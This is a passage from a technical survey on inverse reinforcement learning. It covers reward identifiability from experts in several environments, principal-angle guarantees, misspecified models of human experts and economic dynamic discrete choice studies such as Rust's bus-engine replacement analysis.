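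The first expert lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. The second expert lands in state 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every positive β.

The negative of the true reward makes state 0 the good state. The first expert chooses at random under either reward, so the negated reward fits its behaviour perfectly. The second expert reveals its preference only through how often it takes action 0 in state 0. If β = 0.1, it does so 47.6 percent of the time, while an expert with the negated reward would do so 52.4 percent of the time. Under the negated reward, the second expert's behaviour would fall only about 0.013 short of optimal in total discounted reward, including the entropy bonus.

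In a third environment, the two rewards lead to very different behaviour. Taking action 0 in state 0 keeps the agent there, and every other state-action pair leads permanently to state 1. (The paper prints this rule with the starting state swapped, but its reported loss matches the version above.) An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 quickly, while one with the negated reward stays with probability 0.96 at each step. Averaged over the two possible starting states, the agent with the negated reward loses 4.81 in total, nearly 400 times the shortfall the learner would have had to notice.

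The example shows that nearly explaining both experts is too weak a standard for a reward when the environments are this similar. A learner with perfect data would still recover the true reward, and the example doesn't show that any particular algorithm would return its negative. With β = 0.01, the two rewards predict probabilities of 49.8 and 50.2 percent, and telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 49,000 visits to state 0.

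### Measuring the difference by an angle

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. In each environment, the potential-shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. The reward can be identified well from two experts if the angle between their environments' subspaces is large.

Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those that gave the earlier angles. For two environments, the first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

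In the two-button example, the experts' two lines on the graph of c against a cross at 1.5 degrees, which is also θ₂. (The paper uses one discount factor for all experts, but the definition works for different ones too.)

The angle between two environments can be zero even when their dynamics differ considerably. In the example with the negated reward, when β = 0, one expert lands in state 0 three times out of four and the other one time out of four. The angle is still zero because the shift is the same for every state and action, so it changes each shaping term only by a constant.

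Theorem 3.10 turns the angle into a guarantee. Let ε̂ be the most that either expert's behaviour falls short of optimal under the inferred reward. An agent that follows this reward, in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, then loses at most

ε̂ / (η κ sin²(θ₂/2))

in true reward. The paper averages losses over time by multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ, so the 4.81 above would count as 0.48. The constant η measures how strongly the entropy term holds behaviour in place when the reward changes. The constant κ (σ_R in the paper) measures how visibly behaviour responds to the reward, and is tiny for an expert who almost always takes the same action.

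The proof has three steps. First, if an expert is nearly optimal under the inferred reward, that reward must lie within √(2ε̂/κ) of the true one, ignoring shaping in that expert's environment. It therefore lies in a narrow band around the true reward, parallel to the expert's shaping space. Second, two such bands intersect in a diamond whose far corner is √(2ε̂/κ) / sin(θ₂/2) from the true reward, so the diamond is longer when the angle between the bands is smaller. Third, the loss in a new environment is at most the square of this distance, divided by 2η.

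For the example with the negated reward, the angle and its effect on the guarantee are as follows:

| β | Second principal angle θ₂ | Share of action 0 in state 0, true and negated reward | 1 / sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37° | 49.8% and 50.2% | 98,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.8° | 47.6% and 52.4% | 900 |
| 0.75 | 36° | 29% and 77% | 11 |

For small angles, halving the angle quadruples the guaranteed loss.

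The guarantee covers every true reward in a bounded set, even though a tiny error can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal buttons, as in the section on worst-case theorems. This is possible because Theorem 3.10 measures lost reward rather than STARC distance, and such a reversal loses very little reward.

### How large the constants are

For ordinary (Shannon) entropy, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the constants explicitly. With H = 1/(1 − γ), the guaranteed loss is ε̂ multiplied by

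2H² D |S| |A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ) / (ν² λ sin²(θ₂/2)).

Here R is the largest reward the learner considers possible, D is the largest distance between two such rewards, and ν is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state.

With two states, two actions, a temperature of 1 and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, this multiplier is about 900,000 at a discount factor of 0.5 and about 10¹⁸ at 0.9, even when the angle is 90 degrees. No data set could make ε̂ small enough for such a guarantee to be informative.

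The exponential comes from actions that the expert almost never takes. Their probabilities shrink exponentially as their values fall, so a large change in the reward may barely change the data. The paper also considers Tsallis entropy, under which the probability of a poor action falls only with the square of its disadvantage. This replaces the exponential with a power of H and lowers the multiplier to about 10¹² in the same example. The multiplier is still too large to give a useful guarantee, but the reduction suggests that careful experts are hard to learn from because they make few mistakes.

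The paper's conditions are sufficient for the worst case, and whether the constants can be improved remains open. I trust how the bound varies with the angle much more than the size of the bound, because that variation has a clear geometric reason.

### Transfer from a single expert to nearby dynamics

Two environments that are too similar to identify the reward have an advantage: a reward inferred in one should work fairly well in the other. Theorem 3.11 makes this precise for a single expert. In a new environment with dynamics T′, the loss is at most

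(2/η) × max{2ε̂/κ, D² sin²θmax},

where θmax is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations. The second does not, because it comes from shaping that one expert cannot rule out.

This result requires D to be finite, which excludes the unlimited shaping terms that the worst-case theorems rely on. If the learner can bound the rewards in advance, a small enough change in the dynamics does little harm.

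The paper also bounds the angle itself:

sin θmax ≤ (γ / (1 − γ)) √(|S|/|A|) ‖T − T′‖.

With as many actions as states and γ = 0.9, a change of 0.01 in the dynamics gives an angle whose sine is at most 0.09. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the sine is 0.99, so the angle could take almost any value.

When a learner estimates the angle between two experts' environments from data, the error in the sine of the angle is at most the same factor times the sum of the errors in the two sets of dynamics. In the example with β = 0.1, the sine of θ₂ is 0.067, so these errors must add up to less than about 0.007 for the learner to be sure that the angle isn't zero.

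### Experts who are not exactly optimal

So far, ε̂ has reflected imperfect fitting or limited data, and the experts themselves have followed the model exactly. Appendix J of the paper relaxes this. It compares an expert's actual behaviour with the behaviour that the model predicts from the true reward. If the two earn totals within ε_mis of each other under every permitted reward, the guarantees still hold with ε̂ replaced by

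ε̂ + 2K ε_mis,

where K is the number of experts. Collecting more demonstrations does not reduce the added term.

The single number ε_mis covers unexpected behaviour whatever its cause. The expert may have a slightly different temperature or discount factor from the one assumed, or a mistaken belief about where its actions lead. The two experts may also have slightly different rewards. The guarantee concerns losses calculated with the learner's assumed discount factor and temperature.

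The appendix does not cover errors in the learner's own dynamics, because the predicted behaviour, the simulated policies and the angle all use the true dynamics. An expert whose behaviour deviates only slightly from the model can still mislead the learner badly, because the guarantee multiplies ε_mis by the same factor as ε̂. At the 1.5 degrees of the two-button example, 1/sin²(θ₂/2) alone is about 5,500, which helps explain why a difference of a few percent in temperature could reverse the inferred preference there.

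### Demonstrations needed in theory and in a gridworld

To obtain a small ε̂, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose an algorithm that adjusts the reward in rounds. In each round, it computes and simulates near-optimal behaviour for the current reward in every expert's environment. It then raises the reward for actions that the experts took more often than the simulated agents did, and lowers it for actions they took less often. It returns the average of the rewards from all rounds.

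Theorem 4.1 gives the amount of data that is enough. The number of demonstrations per expert is

128 K log(6|S||A|/δ) / ε̂²,

and the number of rounds is 256K²/ε̂². For two experts on a grid of 36 squares with four actions, an ε̂ of 0.1 at 95 percent confidence takes about 250,000 demonstrations from each expert and 100,000 rounds. Combined with Theorem 3.10, a loss limit in a new environment requires demonstrations in proportion to 1/sin⁴(θ₂/2), so halving a small angle multiplies the data by 16.

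They tested the role of the angle on a grid of this size, in which wind sometimes pushes the agent one square further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The strength is the probability of a push, and it was set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Stronger wind made the two environments differ more and so increased θ₂. The experts had a temperature of 0.3 and a reward of 1 or −1 on ten randomly chosen square-action pairs. The learner received between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations of 100 steps from each expert, and the experiment was repeated with ten random rewards.

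The inferred reward came closer to the true one as the angle and the number of demonstrations increased. It also worked better in two new environments, one with a constant south wind and one with no wind, where each action moved the agent in a different direction than before. The angle made more difference in the second environment, where the old policy would not help. When the angle was small, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's initial reward.

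The experiment supports the ordering that the theory predicts and confirms that the method needs a great deal of data. The authors attribute this need to the algorithm overfitting to chance fluctuations in how often the expert visited each square. However, the learner knew the dynamics, discount factor and temperature exactly, so sampling noise was the only source of error.

### Errors in the policy when there is one environment

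Much of the difficulty comes from trying to recover the true reward rather than any reward that fits. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that observes one expert, knows γ and λ, and looks only for the smallest reward compatible with the expert's behaviour. "Smallest" means having the lowest average squared reward over the states and actions that the expert visits, and only one compatible reward attains this minimum.

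The learner first estimates the policy, then takes λ log π and subtracts the part of it that shaping could explain. This subtraction is an orthogonal projection, which never makes an error longer. Their Theorem 4.5 accordingly finds that the squared error in the reward is at most a constant times

λ² (log(1/α) + 2) × (error in the estimated policy),

where α is the smallest probability that any policy under consideration gives to an action. Rare actions enter only through a logarithm, and nothing in the formula blows up as γ approaches 1.

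With two experts, the same error in the policy can change the inferred reward much more. In the two-button example, an error of 0.01 in the first expert's log-odds changes the inferred a by 0.2. The effects differ because the two learners estimate different things. The indifferent person and the night owl, for example, have the same smallest compatible reward, which poorly describes what at least one of them wants. A stable estimate of this reward is therefore no evidence that the estimate is close to the true reward.

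Even the modest aim can require a lot of data when states are continuous. If d numbers describe the state and the action values have smoothness m (roughly, m derivatives), the squared error falls as N^(−2m/(d+2m)) with N observations, apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 4 and m = 2, halving the (unsquared) error takes 16 times as much data. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even one given the shaping term in advance.

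The error bound depends on the discount factor again when the learner has to approximate the dynamics. Replacing the exact dynamics with an approximation can shift the reward by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the approximation error, multiplied by the size of λ log π. The factor 2γ/(1 − γ) is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99. The practical algorithm also averages over actions using the estimated policy, and the bound on the resulting error contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9 and 100 million at γ = 0.99.

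### Similar environments and discount factors near 1

At least in the examples here, σ and θ₂ shrink in proportion to the difference between the two environments. The possible error in the value functions then grows as the inverse of that difference, and the bound on the loss in a new environment grows as its inverse square. The error in the learner's assumptions therefore has to be smaller than the difference between the environments. For example, if two discount factors differ by 0.01, knowing each to within 0.01 doesn't help.

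Discount factors near 1 cause trouble in several ways, and one of them is an artefact. For any dynamics,

σ ≤ √|A| × √((1 − γ₁)² + (1 − γ₂)²),

because the equations barely respond when we add a constant to one expert's value function. With two actions and both discount factors at 0.99, σ is at most 0.02, and the test in Theorem 8 demands an ε below about 0.01 however different the environments are. But such a constant only adds a constant to the reward. Suppose both discount factors are 0.999, one expert has reliable buttons and the other has buttons that lead to either state at random. The second smallest singular value is then 0.002, but it rises to 0.87 if we remove the constants first. A learner should do this before concluding that its equations are badly conditioned.

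Two discount factors close to 1 are close to each other. An expert with γ = 0.999 looks about ten times as far ahead as one with γ = 0.99, but the angle between them is only 0.26 degrees in the two-button example, where every press takes full effect at once. If the buttons work only one time in ten and otherwise leave the state unchanged, the angle is 2.5 degrees, because looking further ahead matters more when states last longer.

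Slow environments also have a disadvantage, because the same error in the dynamics produces a larger error in the value functions. When a good state lasts for a long time, its value far exceeds its reward at each step, so ‖v‖ grows. In the extreme case, where the expert almost never leaves its state, the differences in value grow like 1/(1 − γ).

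## Simulation experiments with deliberately wrong models

Simulations measure the error in the inferred reward in particular cases, whereas bounds limit how large that error can be. The researcher chooses the expert's true reward, gives the learner a wrong model of the expert, and compares the reward the learner infers with the true one. Most of these experiments use one environment at a time. The results range from mild errors to inferences worse than a blind guess, depending on the size of the modelling error and how the researchers measure the damage.

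### Reward errors that shrink as the model improves

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a more accurate model of a person guarantees a more accurate estimate of their reward. Their learner is given the form of the reward and estimates only its parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal, by choosing the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its model of the person. Reward error is the squared distance between the estimated and true θ. Model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the predicted ones, which is zero when they agree.

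Their Theorem 2 applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations. In each case, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and prefers small numbers if θ is near 0 and large ones if θ is near 1. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that if θ is below 0.001, they give a billion times too much weight to a tiny interval around 1. The learner sees a single choice, the number 1, and concludes that θ is near 1, although for this person that choice is evidence that θ is near 0. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number inside it about three times in ten thousand, so their behaviour barely differs from the prediction.

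Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with exactly the actions in the data. They also prove a positive result for models that are strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least some b > 0. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/b) × divergence,

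where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the estimated θ fits at least as well as the true θ, but no θ can fit better than the person's actual choice probabilities. The estimate's gain in fit over the true θ is therefore at most the divergence. Because of the curvature, if the true θ is a distance d from the estimate, this gain is at least bd²/2, so bd²/2 is also at most the divergence.

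Two corollaries bound the divergence itself. If the person's discount factor is γ and the learner assumes g, the divergence is at most 2|A|R|γ − g| / ((1 − γ)(1 − g)), where R is the largest reward. The bound for wrong dynamics is similar and is proportional to the largest error in the transition probabilities. These bounds are very loose. In the two-button example, assuming a discount factor of 0.92 instead of 0.90 gives a bound of 10, while the actual divergence is about 0.00004.

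The log-concavity assumption rules out any action that becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move only when θ is at most 4 or at least 6. A person who goes up might have θ = 2 or θ = 8, and a tiny modelling error could decide which value the learner infers.

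The next experiments tested natural biases on three 8 × 4 grids, each with a goal, lava and a waypoint. The goal was worth 3 and the waypoint 1, and the agent moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. The true discount factor was 0.98. The simulated people either underestimated the chance of unintended moves or discounted the future too heavily, while the learner assumed they did neither. In all three grids, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences produced small errors.

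The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 observed actions. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft sideways, and others had stopped training too early.

For a test with human data, the group collected games from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model mixed this human policy with a near-optimal one. As the human policy's share rose, the reward error fell, and there was no sign that a small modelling error caused a large reward error. The test supports a steady improvement as the model approaches the human policy. But because the mixtures were built from that policy, the test doesn't show whether a model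 that someone might realistically write down would be close enough.

Skalse and Abate object that the theory assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. They call strong log-concavity "rather opaque", since Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. They also reject the distance between parameters as a measure, for the reasons given earlier. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. They avoided measuring lost reward because some test environments amplify even tiny disagreements between two rewards, so no bound is possible without knowing the test environment.

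The objection about uniqueness seems the most serious. If the reward can be any function of state and action, the curvature is zero in the direction of potential shaping, so b = 0 and there is no longer a bound. The experiments avoid this problem because only one number is unknown. In the gridworlds, the learner considered only goal values between 1 and 4, so its estimate could never be more than 2 from the truth, however bad its model.

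### Short-sighted experts read as noisily rational

Larger modelling errors can do much more harm. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of bias by changing the equation an expert uses to compute the value of its actions. For example, some experts look only a few steps ahead, some discount hyperbolically, and others overestimate their control over chance events.

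The experiments used 20 random environments with 10 states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each state's reward had four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The learner saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to compute the exact probability of each reward function. The measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function. A learner that ignores the data gives each reward function a probability of 1/64 and has a log loss of 4.16.

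When the learner assumed that biased experts were Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 0.1, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the data. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the biases when the learner modelled each one correctly.

In a version of the two-button example, data make the learner less accurate than it was at the start. Pressing a button carries no penalty, the reward for being in state B is either 0.5 or 1, and the learner initially considers both values equally likely. The true value is 1, but the expert has a discount factor of 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.95. The expert presses B 62 percent of the time. The learner's model predicts 72 percent if the reward is 1 and 62 percent if it is 0.5, so the data favor the wrong value. After 300 presses, the learner typically gives the true value a probability of about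 one in a thousand, which raises its log loss from 0.7 to 6.8.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem on a 5 × 5 icy grid with holes and two reward squares. The expert moves as intended 80 percent of the time and loses 10 for falling into a hole. An expert who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the nearby reward at the bottom because the top one is beyond its horizon. A Boltzmann-rational expert would take that path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that this is the case, even though the expert never took the top reward into account.

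A correctly modelled short-sighted expert can be more informative than a rational one. On the same grid, an expert who looks five steps ahead goes to the nearby square if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. A rational expert heads for a larger reward of 4 in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't show whether the nearby square is worth 0 or 1.

The learner can benefit from modelling a bias without knowing its exact strength. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when the learner confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed number of steps of lookahead. These findings are more relevant to slightly wrong assumptions than the main result is, because the main result concerns a model that omits the bias.

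These findings are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, because a bound proportional to the divergence still permits a large reward error when the divergence is large. Log loss also penalizes confident errors more heavily than squared distance does. A learner that puts all its probability on a slightly wrong θ has a small squared error but an infinite log loss.

### Assuming a shorter horizon than the true one

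Assuming a wrong discount factor can help a learner imitate an expert more closely. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) simulated experts who choose optimally with a discount factor of 0.99, and let the learner assume lower values. The learner used the assumed value both to infer a reward and to compute a policy from it. The error was the number of states in which this policy and the expert chose different actions.

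The experiments used two standard algorithms on four tasks, with ten environments per task. In two tasks, the agent had to reach goals on 10 × 10 and 15 × 15 grids, and in the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects. For both algorithms, the best assumed discount factor was below 0.99 in every task and at every amount of data. When data were scarce, raising the assumed discount factor typically reduced the number of wrong actions up to a point, then increased it steeply.

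The learner could find a good discount factor without knowing the true one. It set aside 20 percent of the demonstrations, tried 20 discount factors on the rest, and kept the one that best predicted the held-out actions. The resulting policies were almost as good as those of an oracle that could check every state, and better than those computed with the true discount factor.

Xu and colleagues explain this as protection against overfitting. With a discount factor near 1, many long-term plans can explain the same handful of choices, and these plans disagree about states the learner hasn't seen. Their theorem bounds the loss by the sum of two terms, one for this overfitting and one for planning with the wrong discount factor. Lowering the discount factor reduces the first term but increases the second. The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. At an assumed discount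 factor of 0.9, the planning term alone allows a loss of 90 times the largest reward, while the highest possible total is 100 times that reward.

The overfitting term also depends on the number of policies that are optimal under at least one permitted reward. Xu and colleagues give this number as 1 when the discount factor is zero, but that is true only if all permitted rewards agree on the best immediate action in each state. If the learner may assign reward to any action, every policy is optimal under some permitted reward, whatever the discount factor.

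The experiments measure how well the expert is imitated, so they are not evidence that a shorter horizon produces a more accurate reward. In the extreme case of a discount factor of zero, the inferred reward is the logarithm of the expert's policy. Optimizing this reward reproduces the expert's behavior perfectly in the original environment but fails once the environment changes.

With two experts, the effect of shortening the horizon depends on how the learner does it. Halving both discount factors in the two-button example, from 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.45 and 0.475, gives a = 2 and c = 0, which is the true reward doubled. Using one short horizon for both experts instead removes the difference in discount factors that identifies the reward.

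### Wrong temperatures

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for temperature. The experiment paired simulated experts at several temperatures with learners that assumed each of those temperatures. It measured the difference between expert and learner in the probability of taking the best action in states outside the training data. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a higher temperature, and so a noisier expert, than the true one. A slight overestimate of the noise generally did less harm than an underestimate, probably because a learner that assumes more noise draws weaker conclusions from each choice.

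*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a related test in random games with several agents. The learner inferred what each agent wanted for itself and how much it cared about the others, starting from a prior belief about how close to optimal the agents were. The researchers varied this prior from sharply concentrated to uniform, and the inferred rewards hardly changed. The data can correct a prior, though, so this is a milder test than holding the temperature at a wrong value.

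The prior over rewards mattered far more. When it was nearly uniform, the estimates of what agents wanted for themselves were no better than random guesses, so much of the accuracy in such experiments may come from the prior.

### What is missing for two or more experts

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given a learner a slightly wrong discount factor, temperature or transition model, had it learn from experts in two or more environments, and measured the error in the inferred reward. Villin and colleagues ran the most recent tests with many environments, but they gave their learner the correct dynamics and the experts' actual temperature of 0.05, and they treat a wrong temperature only in theory. The gridworld experiment with two wind directions also used correct inputs. Viano and colleagues tested wrong dynamics, but with a single expert.

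*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* has the closest result. It studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In its experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of assumed discount factors allowed any reward to reproduce all the policies, so a learner that assumed wrong values would usually notice a misfit. Those experiments use rewards that depend only on the state, which makes a perfect fit by accident less likely. The result also doesn't show how wrong the reward would be if the learner accepted the best imperfect fit.

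Experiments with one environment show how much a given bias changes behaviour, which also applies to each expert in a larger set, but they can't show how much the learner magnifies that change when it compares the experts.

Hong and colleagues' formula shows the difference. Suppose a learner assumes that the first expert in the two-button example has a discount factor of 0.92, when it is actually 0.90. In one version, c is correctly fixed at 0, meaning that pressing buttons carries no penalty, and the learner estimates only a from this expert. In the other, the learner also observes the second expert, uses the correct discount factor of 0.95 for it, and estimates both a and c.

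| | One expert, only a unknown | Two experts, a and c unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence | 0.00004 | 0.00002 |
| Curvature b near the true reward | 0.17 | 0.000024 |
| Largest error the formula allows | 0.022 | 1.3 |
| Actual error | 0.022 | 0.92 |

The same mistake does about 40 times as much damage in the second version, even though the average divergence is half as large. The curvature is low because the two experts are similar. A plot of reward error against divergence in the first version would look reassuring, but it would not predict the error in the second.

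With one expert and both a and c unknown, the curvature would be zero and the formula would give no limit at all.

Some mistakes, such as overlooking a difference between two experts' temperatures, can arise only when there is more than one environment. Others, such as a shared error in the discount factors, seem damaging when each expert is analysed separately but largely cancel when the experts are compared.

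### Why the simulated errors are smaller than the worst cases

The gridworld experiments of Hong and colleagues produced no reversals like those in the worst-case theorems, largely because the learner had only one unknown number in its reward and so could not add the large shaping terms that the theorems rely on. In the two-button example, for instance, a learner that fixes c at zero and observes the first expert infers a = 0.90/g, where g is the discount factor it assumes. This is positive for every positive g, so assuming the wrong positive discount factor cannot reverse the preference.

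The theorems are worst-case results, in which the true reward, or the reward that the learner returns, is chosen to make the outcome as bad as possible. Simulations fix a plausible true reward and use an algorithm to estimate it. The simulated biases are also ordinary, such as short-sightedness, whereas the person in Theorem 2 of Hong and colleagues behaves oddly at exactly the observed actions.

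How much harm ordinary, non-adversarial errors do depends on how different the environments are. Suppose the learner's two discount factors in the two-button example have independent, normally distributed errors. The recovered a has the wrong sign in about 1 in 5,000 cases if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, and in about 4 percent of cases if it is 0.02. The true discount factors are only 0.05 apart, so moderately unlucky errors are enough to flip the sign.

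Testing an inferred reward in the training environment also hides some of the damage from a wrong model. In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, an algorithm inferred a reward from drivers who plan seven steps ahead while merging. The cosine similarity between the inferred and true reward parameters was only 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, yet a car that optimised the inferred reward achieved a normalised return of 0.856. For drivers who plan three steps ahead, the similarity was 0.999, but the return was only modestly higher, at 0.939. The imitation error of Xu and colleagues has the same limitation, because the learner needs to reproduce the expert's choices only under the dynamics in which it observed them.

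## Evidence from economic and human data

Field data can show how much an inferred reward changes when a researcher changes an assumption, and how accurately researchers know the quantities that the learner takes as given. They cannot directly measure the error in the inferred reward, because nobody knows the true reward of a real bus manager or car buyer. Researchers can measure that error in simulations because they choose the true reward themselves.

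Most of this evidence comes from economics, where researchers have used dynamic discrete choice models since the 1980s to infer preferences from sequences of choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this field and inverse reinforcement learning, and find that the two have arrived at almost the same mathematics with different aims. Machine-learning researchers mostly want an agent that behaves well, while economists want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy.

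Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under this tax, then used those preferences to predict what the owners would choose in a new environment with a lower tax.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, maintenance superintendent of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Every month, Zurcher could keep a bus running or replace its engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Running costs rise with mileage. A replacement costs a fixed amount and resets the mileage to zero. The main data cover 104 buses and 8,156 monthly decisions.

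Zurcher also knew things the data do not record, such as whether a part had just failed or the service bays were full. The model therefore adds to each action's reward a random shock that Zurcher sees before choosing. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side, the choice probabilities follow the same softmax formula as the entropy-regularised policy, with the temperature λ as the scale of the shocks. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models produce the same action values and the same policy, so data on states and actions cannot distinguish them.

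The two readings can still matter to someone who uses the reward. In the evening example, the indifferent person stays up late half the time at λ = 1. If each choice responds to a real shock, such as a friend being in town, the freedom to respond is worth 0.69 an evening, and an assistant that imposed a fixed bedtime would remove that value. If the randomness is just error, imposing the bedtime would do no harm.

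Rust estimated the costs twice, with monthly discount factors of 0.9999 and 0. A factor of 0 means that Zurcher considers only the current month's costs. Ignoring the shocks, he then replaces an engine when running the bus for that month would cost more than a new engine. The table gives the results for the newer buses, assuming that running costs rise linearly with mileage. Choices alone do not determine the scale of the shocks, but replacing one of these engines cost $9,499 according to Zurcher's records, and this figure converts the estimates into dollars.

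| | Discount factor 0.9999 | Discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, in units of λ | 11.73 | 8.30 |
| Running-cost parameter | 4.83 | 109.90 |
| Log-likelihood | −2,708.4 | −2,710.7 |
| λ in dollars | $810 | $1,145 |
| Extra monthly running cost at 200,000 miles | $156 | $5,032 |

A patient manager replaces a bus engine to save on years of running costs, whereas a manager who considers only the current month must recover the whole expense within that month. To explain the same replacements, a model of the second manager must assume that old buses are enormously expensive to run. The two models explain the replacements about equally well.

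The two sets of estimates give different predictions of what Zurcher would do in other circumstances. Suppose the company decides to scrap its whole fleet at the end of the month. Under the first set, the probability that he replaces an engine with 200,000 miles on it is about 1 in 100,000. Under the second, it is 2 percent, the same as in any other month, because that set assumes he ignores the future.

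The choices slightly favour a discount factor of 0.9999 over 0. Rust's test rejects 0 for these buses with a p-value of 0.029, but this result depends on the linear cost function. With a cubic cost function, the gap in log-likelihood shrinks from 2.4 to 0.1. If running costs can take any value at each mileage, the two discount factors fit equally well to every digit that Rust reports. This is a real-data example of the undetectable discount error described earlier.

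*Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?* (Ferrall, 2023) resolved discrepancies in how the original study and later archives had transformed the data, and replicated Rust's twelve estimates and six main tests. The estimates changed modestly and the p-values hardly at all. The discrepancies had similar effects for both discount factors.

The dollar figures seem more persuasive to me than the test. If a bus cost an extra $5,000 a month to run, the extra cost would exceed the price of a new engine within two months, and the company would notice this in its accounts. Rust had no data on operating costs, so he could not check the figures this way.

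Zero and 0.9999 are also extreme values, and most mistakes will be smaller. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a saving five years away keeps 77 percent of its weight, so assuming that rate instead of Rust's 0.1 percent would probably change the inferred running costs by tens of percent at most.

### What choices reveal once the discount factor is fixed

Economists proved their counterpart of Theorem 1 almost twenty years before Cao and colleagues. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that once the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the choices. If any of these assumptions changes, a different set fits equally well.

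In Theorem 1, the learner can freely choose one number for each state, the value v(s). Here, fixing the payoff of the reference action in each state removes that freedom. Magnac and Thesmar show that if the researcher fixes the discount factor and the shocks but not the reference payoffs, the choices still determine the difference in value between two plans. One plan takes some action now and the reference action next time, and the other takes the reference action both times. After that, both plans continue optimally.

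In Zurcher's case, replacement can serve as the reference action. The first plan runs the old engine this month and replaces it next month, while the second replaces the engine in both months. Replacement resets the mileage, so both plans lead to the same future, and comparing them only requires weighing this month's running cost against the price of an engine. Few decisions have this structure. Without it, the difference between the plans mixes present payoffs with future ones.

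A wrong reference payoff can do as much harm as a wrong discount factor. Suppose an economist observes the expert with a discount factor of 0.90 in the two-button example and assumes that pressing A has a payoff of zero in both states. Its true payoff in state B is 1, because the expert likes being there. The only reward that fits the economist's assumption is 0.9 for pressing B in either state. A learner inferred the same false reward earlier by assuming that identical experts differed, and it fails in the same way after someone swaps the wires.

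A second expert with a discount factor of 0.95 would expose this mistake, because the payoff inferred for the same action would be 0.95, which contradicts the 0.90 inferred from the first expert. Rawat and Rust call the assumption that the reference payoffs are known "far from innocuous". The assumption is fairly safe in Zurcher's case, since a new engine costs the same whatever the mileage of the old one.

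### Situations that change the future but not the present

Researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, according to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018). The paper instead studies how to infer it from situations that differ in what happens later but not in an action's immediate value.

In one data set on American prescription-drug insurance, for example, patients paid 25 percent of any further cost while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then 100 percent until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after passing $2,510, while one who plans ahead and is close to that threshold late in the year cuts back before reaching it. If a drug is worth the same to the patient at two levels of spending below the threshold, any difference in purchases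 between those levels reflects concern for later costs.

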